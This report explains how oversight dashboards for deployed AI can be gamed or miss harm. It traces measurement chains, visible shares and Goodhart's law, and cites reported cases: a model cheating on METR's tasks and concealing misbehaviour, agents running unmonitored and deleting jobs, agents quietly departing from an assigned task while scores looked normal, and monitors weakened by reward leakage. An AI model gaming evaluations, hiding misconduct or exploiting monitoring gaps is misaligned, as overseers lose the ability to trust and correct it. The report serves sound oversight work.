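# Testing AI oversight metrics for gaming and blind spots before they govern deployments

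## What an oversight dashboard is and how its measures can mislead

An oversight dashboard is a set of regularly updated measurements that people use to supervise an AI system in use. It usually includes test scores, which measure how well the system does on a prepared set of tasks, and incident counts, which cover only the harmful events that somebody noticed, reported and classed as harmful. It also usually includes user ratings from those who answered a survey, and monitoring coverage, which is how much of the system's activity anyone checks, such as the share of conversations that a reviewer or an automated detector reads. Coverage is the easiest of these to leave out, but the others are hard to interpret without it. If reviewers found two incidents in a week after reading only one in a hundred conversations, they could have missed many more that they would have seen by reading every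 conversation.

There is no settled standard for what an oversight dashboard should show. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorted the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories: functionality (whether the system works as intended), operational (whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure), human factors (whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality), security (whether it withstands attack and misuse), compliance (whether it follows the rules that apply to it) and large-scale impacts (whether it promotes human flourishing). The report describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as still at an early stage. A company that builds a dashboard today therefore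 largely decides for itself what to count, and it will be tempted to count what its software already logs. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists this temptation as one of four main causes of bad metrics, because what is easy to measure is rarely what is important.

### A customer-service assistant with four targets

An invented company uses an AI assistant to answer customers in a chat window. The assistant can explain things, look up orders and change bookings, but it has to pass every refund request to an employee. The company's dashboard shows four numbers. All figures in this example, here and later, are illustrative.

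| Displayed number | How the company counts it | Weekly target (illustrative) | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved without a human | The chat ends without a transfer to an employee, and the customer does not write again within three days | At least 70% | Problems solved |
| Response time | Median wait for a reply | Under 20 seconds | Prompt help |
| User ratings | Mean score, from 1 to 5, among customers who answer the survey | At least 4.2 | Satisfied customers |
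| Serious incidents | Events that someone reports and a review team classes as serious | No more than 2 | Harm to customers |

If all four numbers meet their targets for four weeks in a row, the company lets the assistant issue refunds of up to $100 without an employee's approval. Granting that permission is the governed decision, meaning any release, expansion, restriction or payment that depends on a metric. Each of the four numbers is a proxy, something the company measures in place of what matters to it.

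The main metric is common in the industry. Best Buy, the American electronics retailer, raised the share of calls resolved without a human by more than 50%, according to PYMNTS's *Best Buy Uses AI to Stop Passing Customers Around*. The same article reports that, across the industry, 96% of contact-centre leaders believe context survives a handoff from AI to a human, while 83% of consumers say they still have to repeat themselves. In *Contact center AI shifts focus to resolution*, Knight (2026) reports that two industry analysts argue companies should rely less on the older measures of containment and deflection, which track how well a system keeps customers away from human staff, and should ask whether the customer's need was met across the whole journey. The invented company's counting rule cannot distinguish a customer whose problem went away from one who gave up, so the word "resolved"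 in its metric's name does not show that the company measures whether needs were met.

### What changes when a number decides something

That flaw does limited damage while the dashboard only informs people, because a manager who sees 70% and suspects that some of those customers gave up can discount the figure. Once 70% triggers the refund power, the assistant gets that power whether or not anyone doubts the figure, and everyone who wants the assistant to have it has a reason to care about the figure itself. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that a measure becomes a metric when someone uses it to make decisions.

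Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", in a paper that Central Banking identifies as *Problems of monetary management*. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that appears to be his own, explains that central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation by steering the money supply. Each bank picked the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures that the banks had picked. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities; McIntyre (2000) traces it through her to an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin.

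The social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar view independently, and arguably earlier. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will be under to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. American police departments whose superiors judged them by clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved, could improve the figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which corrupts the indicator. Offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to unsolved burglaries, some of which he may not have committed, also distorts the process of justice.

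Neither law is a theorem. The first-person account describes Goodhart's remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Strathern's version is too strong if read literally, because many targets still carry some information. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the size of the effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. This report uses "optimisation pressure" to mean how hard training, selection or management pushes towards a higher score. On this view, a company can usefully ask how much pressure a particular metric can withstand and how it fails.

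### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, a system can be in various states *s*. The person in charge, called the regulator, cares about a goal *G(s)* but can observe only a proxy *M(s)*, and accepts any state for which *M(s)* reaches some threshold *c*. For the customer-service company, a state is a version of the assistant at work in a given week, *G* is the share of problems it solves, *M* is the displayed resolution rate and *c* is 70%. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which *M* and *G* can diverge.

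In the simplest model of the *regressional* mechanism, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, *M = G + noise*, so selecting for a high *M* selects for both a high *G* and lucky noise. Suppose the company tries out many versions of the assistant, whose true resolution rates are normally distributed around 68%, and half of the variance in the measured rates comes from chance, such as a week of easy questions. A version that scores 71% clears the target, but its expected true rate is halfway between 68% and 71%, or 69.5%, which is below the target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest mechanism to beat because Bayesian statistics supplies this correction. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both can be right, because the correction gives the company a realistic estimate but does not remove the noise or show which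 version got lucky.

In the *extremal* case, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not beyond it. Between 60 and 20 seconds, quicker replies from the assistant may well go with better service. If engineers push the median down to two seconds, the assistant may no longer have time to look up the customer's order before it answers. Manheim and Garrabrant liken this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. No correction fitted to the ordinary range will help. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal mechanism as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as the pressure rises.

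A causal failure occurs when the person in charge acts on something that links the goal to the metric, and the link breaks. Until now, customers whose problem the assistant had solved did not ask for an employee, so a lack of transfers was decent evidence of solved problems. Then the company redesigns its chat window and moves the button for reaching an employee down two menus. Fewer customers find it, so the resolution rate goes up although the assistant solves no more problems than before. This can happen even if everyone understood the original relationship correctly.

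Giving the assistant the power to issue refunds is itself an intervention of this kind. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, and builds so many that they change the wind. The four weeks of good results were collected when the assistant could not pay anyone. Once it can, people who want money they are not owed have a reason to write to it, so the mix of cases will no longer match the one in those four weeks.

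In the *adversarial* case, another party with its own aims causes the damage, by any of the routes above. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect here, named after a (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Suppose the company pays the assistant's vendor a bonus for a high resolution rate. The vendor changes the software so that each question in a conversation opens its own case. The many simple questions now count as resolved cases and outnumber the one difficult complaint that prompted the customer to write.

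The mechanisms often occur together, and they differ in how much harm they can do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the metric is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how likely very large discrepancies between the goal and the metric are, which is described by the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, and that long tails favour the strong form. Roughly, chasing a resolution rate that is always slightly off wastes effort, but if the rate is occasionally far off, a hard enough search for the highest score will tend to find those cases.

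### Gaming without a cheat

Gaming here means raising a metric without the improvement it is meant to show, whether or not anyone intends to. The vendor that split its cases probably knew what it was doing, but much gaming can happen without anyone realizing it.

A model can learn to game a measure through training. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which scores answers in place of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and training yields longer answers that are no better. An assistant trained on user ratings could drift towards flattery in the same way, as a 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o did. The 2022 paper set aside the case in which a model actively manipulates the reward model,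 on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak to do so. That is less safe to assume now, as Rao and colleagues cite findings that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently under test.

A developer can game the resolution rate through its choice of which version to ship. If the team builds twenty versions and ships the one with the highest score, that score is subject to regressional error, even though no version changed in response to the metric and every test was fair. Operators can game the rate through how they handle cases. A supervisor who sends complicated complaints straight to employees, and leaves them out of the assistant's total, may be giving those customers better service while making the assistant look more capable than it is. Economists have formal models of how effort shifts towards what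 an employer measures. A vendor that writes the monthly report has to decide whether a wrongly cancelled booking is a serious incident or a customer misunderstanding, and it will keep the count of serious incidents at two if it makes a series of defensible decisions to classify such cases as misunderstandings.

The company's managers also have a stake in the results. According to the first-person account of Goodhart's law, authorities that have set a target often want to show success, and may hold back when they notice someone manipulating the result. Managers who promised the board an assistant that issues refunds have the same incentive.

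### Gaming and blind spots

A dashboard can also mislead when nobody is trying to improve its numbers. A blind spot is a kind of harm, user, setting or period that the dashboard cannot register. If the assistant misreads messages from customers who write in a second language, and those customers neither complain nor answer surveys, their trouble is off-dashboard harm, meaning harm that changes no displayed number. This blind spot would have existed from the first day, before anyone set a target.

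The visible share is the fraction of real harmful events that reach the displayed count. Suppose eight customers suffer serious harm in a week and two of those events reach the dashboard. The visible share is 25%, and the company meets its target. If harm then rises to twenty events while the visible share falls to 10%, the dashboard still shows two.

That fall could come from a new blind spot, for example if the company opens a telephone line whose calls nobody reviews. It could also come from gaming, for example if the reporting form grows longer as the fourth week approaches. Readers cannot distinguish the two from the displayed numbers alone, but the tests for them differ. A tester looks for gaming by putting pressure on the metric and checking whether the score still tracks the real outcome. Testing for a blind spot requires harm that is known from a source other than the dashboard.

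### Red-teaming the instruments

Red-teaming usually means attacking the model by trying to make it produce outputs that it should not. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that such an exercise can show that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. It advises readers to treat the findings as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions.

Red-teaming the assistant means trying, in a test environment, to talk it into something like a refund that the customer is not owed. When testers red-team the dashboard, they start with that refund already paid and check whether the incident count rises, how long it takes, and who could have stopped the event from being counted. Either test can pass while the other fails. If the assistant resists every attempt but the incident count is broken, the company will learn nothing from the dashboard when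 an attempt later succeeds.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay on AI governance in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues for this second kind of scrutiny. It proposes that overseers ask, "can we still trust what the evaluation is measuring?" As a warning, it cites Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance while the test ran. The essay also claims that AI models adapt to evaluations directly, with nothing in between. This seems too strong for many deployed systems. An assistant whose parameters stay fixed does not learn from its dashboard results. Those results influence it through the people who retrain it, rewrite its instructions or pick its successor, and a tester can interview those people.

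### The order of work

For the customer-service company, testers first follow a wrongly handled case from the customer to the displayed count and note each point where it could drop out. They use this to predict who would gain from a better number and what each of them, including the model, is likely to do to get one. From these predictions, they decide where to attack the scoring system. They then raise the pressure in steps, checking the scores against a reference judgement, which is a slower and more trusted assessment such as a careful reading of the whole case by experienced staff.

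Next they plant known failures among ordinary cases and measure recall, the fraction that the dashboard reports. Planting covers only the failures that somebody thought of, so they also have to look outside the dashboard for kinds of harm that nobody listed, such as in complaints to banks or among customers who left. Then they repair the dashboard. They may add a new counting rule or a counter-metric, a second number that worsens when someone games the first. Either change makes a new dashboard, which the company has to test again. The company decides what four good weeks should entitle the assistant to do only after these steps. This may be refunds of $20 with an employee checking a sample, or no refunds yet.

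## Tracing how a harm becomes a number

Suppose a customer has booked hotel rooms in two cities and asks the company's assistant to cancel one. The assistant cancels the wrong one and tells him everything is in order. He thanks it and closes the chat. Three weeks later he arrives at a hotel that has no room for him and calls the company, and an employee finds him another room. The count of serious incidents does not change, because nothing in the chat looked wrong and nobody connected the phone call to it. The resolution rate even goes up slightly, because he did not ask for an employee during the chat or write again within three days.

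A tester who starts from the dashboard will never come across this case, so the tracing has to start from the event.

### The measurement chain

After a harmful event happens, it has to get through seven steps before a manager sees it as part of a number.

| Step | What has to happen | What can drop out at the customer-service company | Who controls the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | The harm leaves a sign in some record | Mistakes that customers discover after the chat ends | Designers of the assistant |
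| Logging | Software stores the record | Chats that crash, and phone calls | Engineers |
| Sampling | A person or a program selects the record for checking | Chats in languages that no reviewer reads | The manager who sets the review budget |
| Flagging | A detector or a reviewer marks it as a possible harm | Polite customers, if the detector looks for angry words | The detector's supplier, and whoever sets its threshold |
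| Classification | A review team decides that it was a serious incident | Wrong cancellations that the team files as misunderstandings | The review team and whoever wrote its guidelines |
| Aggregation | An analyst adds it to a total, a rate or an average | Cases that arrive after the week has closed | The analyst |
| Display | The result appears on the page that managers read | Figures for small groups, and corrections to earlier weeks | Whoever commissioned the dashboard |

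Some events take a shorter route. A written complaint, for example, may go straight to the review team without passing through a detector. The tester draws a separate chain for each route and checks that an event that arrives by two routes counts only once.

At each step, the tester asks which cases are lost, who controls the step, and whether anyone would notice if it stopped working. Anyone who can make a step pass on fewer cases can lower the number without reducing the harm, so the tester looks for people who control several steps in a row or have a stake in the result. A vendor that supplies the detector and writes the monthly report fits both descriptions.

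### The visible share

Each step has a pass rate, the fraction of harmful events reaching it that get through. The visible share *V* is the product of the pass rates, *V = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ*. If *N* harmful events happen, the displayed count is *N × V*, plus any false alarms the review team accepts.

In the example, 1,000 conversations in a year do harm that meets the company's own definition of serious. The next year, the company lets the assistant change bookings after the chat has closed. The assistant makes more mistakes, and customers discover more of them later, from a card statement or at a hotel desk. Harm rises by 40%, while the share of harmful cases visible in the conversation falls by half. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that the remaining steps lose nothing. The detector reads every logged chat, and every case the team classes as serious reaches the display.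 All figures are illustrative.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Harm shows within the conversation | 50%, leaving 500 | 25%, leaving 350 |
| Logged | 90%, leaving 450 | 90%, leaving 315 |
| Flagged | 60%, leaving 270 | 60%, leaving 189 |
| Classed as serious | 50%, leaving 135 | 50%, leaving about 95 |
| Visible share | 13.5% | 6.75% |

The dashboard shows a 30% improvement in a year when harm grew by 40%. This could also change the company's decision about whether to give the assistant refund power. Counted incidents averaged 2.6 a week in the first year, above the company's target of two, and 1.8 in the second. If counted incidents arrive independently and at random, the chance that every week in a given four-week run meets the target rises from about 7% to about 28%. The assistant has become more likely to get refund power even though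 it does more harm, because more of that harm happens where the company does not look.

The count gives only the product of *N* and *V*, so a 29% fall in the visible share, *V*, would have been enough to keep it flat despite a 40% rise in *N*, since 1.4 × 0.71 is about 1.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, applied similar reasoning when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on tasks and tried to conceal misbehaviour, but did so fairly openly. METR (2026) was somewhat reassured by this openness, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. In the terms used here, METR would want to know whether *N* or *V* had fallen.

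A perfect detector would raise the first year's count from 135 to 225, and adding a perfect review team would raise it to 450. The other 550 cases left no usable record in the chat logs, so no improvement to detection or review can recover them.

Each pass rate has to cover only the events that passed the earlier steps. Suppose the company tests its detector on all 900 harmful chats in the log, including those in which the harm does not show, and the detector flags 270, or 30%. An analyst who multiplies that 30% by the 50% of cases in which the harm shows counts the same loss twice, and gets a visible share of about 7% instead of the correct 13.5%.

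Some pass rates are much easier to measure than others. For logging, the tester can compare the number of stored chats with an independent count, such as the one on the vendor's bill. For classification, experienced staff can reread a sample of flagged cases, including those the team dismissed, and compare their judgements with the team's. To estimate the flagging rate, the tester has to plant failures and see how many are flagged. To estimate the share of harms that leave any trace, the tester needs evidence from outside the company's records.

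Small errors in these estimates compound. If the company overstates each of its four pass rates by a tenth, it will estimate the visible share at nearly 20%. It will then infer from 135 counted incidents that there were about 680 harmful conversations, when there were 1,000. It should therefore give a range for the visible share and be wary of any single figure.

### Losses at random and losses in a pattern

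Sampling is the easiest loss to correct if the company samples at random. If reviewers read a random 5% of chats and find four serious incidents, the best estimate for all chats is 80, though chance alone makes anything from about 20 to about 200 plausible. If the sampling rule leaves out a whole category of chats, reviewers can't use the sample to estimate how many incidents that category contains.

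Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a working chain of this kind in its August 2026 Risk Report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the description at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Automated monitors scan much of what Anthropic's staff do with Claude, at sampling rates that depend on the type of use. A second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest, so that the most worrying actions reach researchers, who manually review about 50 records a week.

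According to Mowshowitz, the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the true alarms. He argues that this is probably tolerable if the losses are roughly random, because enough true alarms still get through to reveal a problem. He worries more that the losses follow a pattern, or that a model could learn to fool the filter. He also objects to exempting some activity from monitoring because it seems harmless, and would rather give every output a small chance of being selected.

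His distinction matters for any dashboard. If a filter loses half of all cases at random, the count is too low by a steady factor but the trend can still be informative, whereas a filter that loses every case from one type of customer creates a blind spot.

### Steps that failed without anyone noticing

The same Risk Report has a chapter on safety process failures, which describes several occasions when Anthropic's own checks did not work. These cases are unusually useful evidence because companies rarely publish such failures. But they include only failures that Anthropic found and chose to release, so they cannot show how common such failures are.

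Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model's rewards in training depend on that text, it can learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable, and monitors then learn less from it. Anthropic discovered that it had mistakenly included this reasoning in its reward calculations. It estimated that the mistake affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and between 0.2% and 2.7% for several other recent models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic believes the mistake substantially damaged monitors' ability to learn from Mythos Preview's reasoning. The company had earlier thought it had removed almost all such errors, but then found more.

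Logging failed in another case. Anthropic was not monitoring an employee's use of AI when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The task included starting further agents, which ran without monitoring or the usual permission checks. Anthropic found out because an agent deleted several other jobs, apparently by accident. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on the episode, adds that the team could not establish exactly what the agent had intended because logs were missing.

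*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes a third case, in which the records existed but nobody was reading them. Anthropic had set several Claude agents to search for training data that looks harmless but makes a model misbehave, as part of research into preventing this. The agents shared a notebook and sent their results to an automated scoring program. One agent became uneasy about the task, decided to refine known techniques instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Others followed its example, but the scores stayed normal. After three days someone thought progress was slow, opened the notebook and found the explanation. The scoring program was working as designed, but it scored only the data the agents submitted, and the researchers had taken normal scores as a sign that the agents were still doing the task.

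The largest failure is in another part of the Risk Report, on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking, along with the logging that would have brought suspicious chats to a reviewer.

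Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and searched them afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from other people deliberately testing the safeguards, and 62 came from neither group. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the 378 deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, but the search was itself a measurement chain, and its result depends on how many dangerous chats Claude Sonnet 5 missed.

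The contractor case also shows why a tester should look for a single switch that controls two steps, in this case blocking and logging. If only blocking fails, the log fills with alarming records and someone investigates. If both fail, the log records less harm than it does when both work. Any dashboard that drew on those logs would have shown zero for the contractor platforms, just as it would if nobody had asked a dangerous question. In February 2026, with the gap still open, Anthropic published a rating of "very low" for the risk in question. It has since revised the rating to "low", and The Next Web quotes its admission that the February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

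A company can guard against this with little effort by displaying how many items entered and left each step next to the incident count. If the detector normally reads 10,000 chats a day and read none yesterday, the dashboard should show "not measured" instead of zero. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* proposes that a separate service record every task before it starts, so that someone can later compare those tasks with the resulting logs.

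### One rule for classification, three results

Classification can decide the result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate it for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended.

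| How METR scored a detected attempt to cheat | Time horizon (point estimate) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three rows use the same model and the same recorded attempts. Only the scoring rule differs, yet the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. There is a case for each rule. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure seems right because the model has not done the task, but it understates the model's ability if the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts is not neutral, because the model had cheated on several of the long tasks that carry the most information about a long time horizon. Without those attempts, METR had too little evidence,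 which is why the interval is so wide.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. To judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, it relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. All three figures also depend on how many attempts to cheat METR detected, because every scoring rule counts an undetected attempt as an honest success.

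METR also disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

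For the customer-service company, the equivalent of a cheating attempt might be a chat that the assistant closes by wrongly telling the customer that an employee already has his case. The company could score the chat as resolved, unresolved or invalid. It should choose before it sees how each option affects the resolution rate. If the choice determines whether the rate meets the 70% target, the company should show the managers more than one figure.

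### Whether the number measures what its name promises

A chain could have a visible share of 100% and still count the wrong thing. Suppose that under the company's guidelines, an incident counts as serious only if the customer loses more than $500. The traveller with no hotel room lost little money, so the review team would be following the guidelines correctly if it left him out, even though he lost an evening and perhaps missed a meeting.

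Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the extent to which a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Nobody can directly observe "customer harm", or "safety" and "reasoning ability" in tests of language models, so somebody has to decide which observable events will stand for them. At a June 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described construct validity in terms of realism, as the extent to which an evaluation mirrors the real-world condition it is meant to model. He gave it priority over the other qualities of a good evaluation that the panel had listed, such as reliability and scalability, and noted that people who evaluate chatbots have little data on how the public uses them.

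Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research named several kinds of validity at the same workshop, and a tester can turn them into checks. Content validity concerns whether a measurement covers the parts of the concept. The company can check this by listing the ways the assistant can hurt a customer, such as lost money, lost time or exposed personal details, and confirming that the definition of a serious incident covers each. Convergent validity concerns whether different measurements of the same thing agree. If the incident count falls while complaints to the company's telephone line rise, at least one of them is not tracking harm. Wallach also mentioned consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people use the measurement. A count that is good enough for engineers to decide which bug to fix first may be a poor basis for giving the assistant access to money.

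Definitions can also leave people out. New York City's Local Law 144, the first law in the United States to require bias audits of automated hiring tools, covers differences by race, ethnicity and sex, but does not require an audit for discrimination against disabled applicants. In an account recorded by the National Academies, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy organisation, said that advocates who asked why were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. It is hard to measure, because many applicants do not disclose a disability, and disabilities differ so much that a single average for disabled people could hide discrimination against those with particular disabilities.

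Because the audit omits disability, it cannot detect harm to disabled applicants, yet an employer can still truthfully announce that its hiring tool passed the bias audit the law requires. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind argued at the workshop that evaluators should rank risks by their potential effect on vulnerable people and on large groups, not by ease of measurement. She suggested interviews, surveys and laboratory studies of people using the system where a benchmark is inadequate. Wallach considered some information about an important risk far better than none. Even without a precise disability score, a dashboard or an audit could at least list disability as unmeasured and report what interviews with disabled applicants had found.

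### Totals, rates and averages

Even when the review team has classified every case correctly, the analyst who adds them up can produce a misleading figure, most simply by changing the denominator. Suppose the company reports 135 serious incidents in 100,000 conversations, or 1.35 per thousand. If it then starts counting 100,000 automatic delivery notices as conversations, the rate halves, although the harm to customers hasn't changed.

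A denominator can also be unclear from the start. Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and that its models had hacked real websites in three incidents during evaluations. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. Mowshowitz takes 141,006 to be the number of times a model had unintended access to the open internet. Three in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, but if only some of the runs had such access, the risk in those runs was higher.

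A change in the mix of cases can raise an average even when performance gets worse on every type of case. In the illustrative figures below, the assistant gets slightly worse at both simple questions and complaints. But a supervisor has begun sending most complaints straight to employees, so simple questions make up more of the assistant's work.

| | Simple questions resolved | Complaints resolved | Simple questions as a share of all cases | Overall resolution rate |
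|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 40% | 60% | 64% |
| After | 78% | 38% | 85% | 72% |

The overall rate passes the 70% target. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to compare like with like, either by showing each type of case separately or by recalculating the new average with the old mix of cases, which gives 62%, below the target.

An average can hide a small group's low ratings even when the mix stays the same. If 95% of survey answers come from customers who rate the assistant 4.3 on average, and 5% from customers who write in a second language and rate it 2.5, the mean is 4.21 and meets the target of 4.2. At the National Academies workshop, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face called for disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting how well a system works for each group of people it affects. But figures for small groups are noisy, and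 the company has to know which customers belong to which group. Disaggregated evaluation also won't help with customers who never answer the survey.

Delayed reporting is the most important problem for a decision made after four weeks. Suppose that customers will eventually report five serious incidents from every week of the assistant's work, but report only two of the five in the week when they happen. If the company finalizes each week's figure on Sunday night, it will record two incidents a week for four weeks and grant the refund power. If it keeps updating the figures, the older weeks will rise towards five while the latest still shows two, and a careless reader will see a steady improvement. The analyst can avoid both errors by comparing weeks at the same age, for instance by counting the incidents the company knew of 60 days after each week ended, but the decision then has to wait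 for those 60 days.

Real delays can be much longer. The bioweapon classifiers were off for eleven months before Anthropic corrected the problem. The company learned of the three hacking incidents only from a review of old evaluation runs, prompted by events at OpenAI. Regulators also learn of incidents late. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the duty begins only when the company knows of one. A company that rarely searches its old records will therefore have fewer incidents to report.

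## Predicting how people and models will respond to a metric

Once testers have traced how an event becomes a number, they know who could change that number at each step. They then have to predict who is likely to change it, and how. They can do much of this before anyone games the metric, because the easy ways to raise a number are often obvious to the people who work with it.

The testers first list everyone who gains when the metric improves, including any model trained on it, and note what each can change. They then look for the easiest way to raise the score and ask how that would affect outcomes the dashboard does not measure. At the customer-service company, the list might look like this.

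| Who gains | What they can change | Cheapest way to gain a point | Effect on unmeasured outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant, while developers train it on user ratings | What it tells customers | Sound certain and agreeable | Customers act on wrong answers and find out later |
| The vendor's engineers, who earn a bonus on the resolution rate | The assistant's instructions and tools | Make it end chats sooner | More customers give up |
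| The supervisor, whose team has to meet the 70% target | Which cases reach the assistant | Send hard cases to employees | Other customers wait longer for an employee |
| The review team, whose manager wants no more than two serious incidents | How it classifies borderline cases | Call them misunderstandings | Nobody looks for the cause |
| Managers who promised the board an assistant that pays refunds | When the four weeks begin | Choose a quiet month | The assistant meets its first busy season with access to money |

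Comparing how much work each response takes makes the prediction more precise. Suppose, for illustration, that the resolution rate is 68%, two points short of the target. The vendor's engineers could repair the assistant's order search, which would take 200 hours and add two points because the assistant would solve more problems. They could also make it end chats sooner, which would take four hours and add three points, mostly from customers who give up. Each point would take 100 hours of work if they repair the search, but less than an hour and a half if they shorten the chats. The engineers may sincerely believe that customers like short chats, and the higher rate on the dashboard will seem to confirm it.

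The testers should also write down what else they expect to see, so that the prediction can turn out wrong. If the rate rises because customers are giving up, more of those customers should call the company the following month, whereas fewer should call if it rises because the search works.

### Why effort moves towards the measured task

Economists have long studied this problem. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages, although the standard theory recommended paying for results. They pointed out that most jobs consist of several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. Paying for results on one task makes people work harder at it but give less attention to the rest.

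Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking. Teachers can also cheat. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure, though with some error, and another that the employer cannot measure at all. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The best size for that bonus depends on this quantity:

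*B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)*

*B₁* is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and *B₂* is the same for the unmeasured task. The *C* terms describe how the worker's private cost of effort changes, and the ratio *C₁₂/C₂₂* is how much effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. The full formula divides the result by a term that makes the bonus smaller when the measurement is noisy or the worker dislikes risk.

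Suppose an extra hour of closing cases is worth $30 to the customer-service company, and an hour of checking answers is worth $50. If a worker gives up half an hour of checking for every extra hour of closing cases, the company gains $30 − $25, or $5, so it should pay only a small bonus. If the worker gives up a full hour, the company loses $20, and any bonus for closing cases does more harm than good, even if the company can count closed cases perfectly.

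The sign of the ratio matters as much as its size, because effort on one task can also make another easier. An assistant that learns to read a customer's order before it answers will probably solve more problems and make fewer mistakes, in which case rewarding solved problems also improves accuracy. Testers therefore have to ask whether the easiest way to gain a point supports or competes with each unmeasured outcome.

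Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, using the example of a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful. They assume that the job is worthless without some care, that the contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and that he doesn't mind how he divides it between finishing on time and being careful. Any bonus for punctuality then leads him to put all his effort into punctuality, so the owner does best to pay a fixed wage. The result is best read as a limiting case, because a contractor who takes pride in careful work would not abandon it for a small bonus. Weaker incentives are still one possible remedy for a gamed metric.

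There is some evidence that employers behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research which found that where individual sales were hard to measure, electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents on commission. However, this finding does not show how the salespeople divided their effort.

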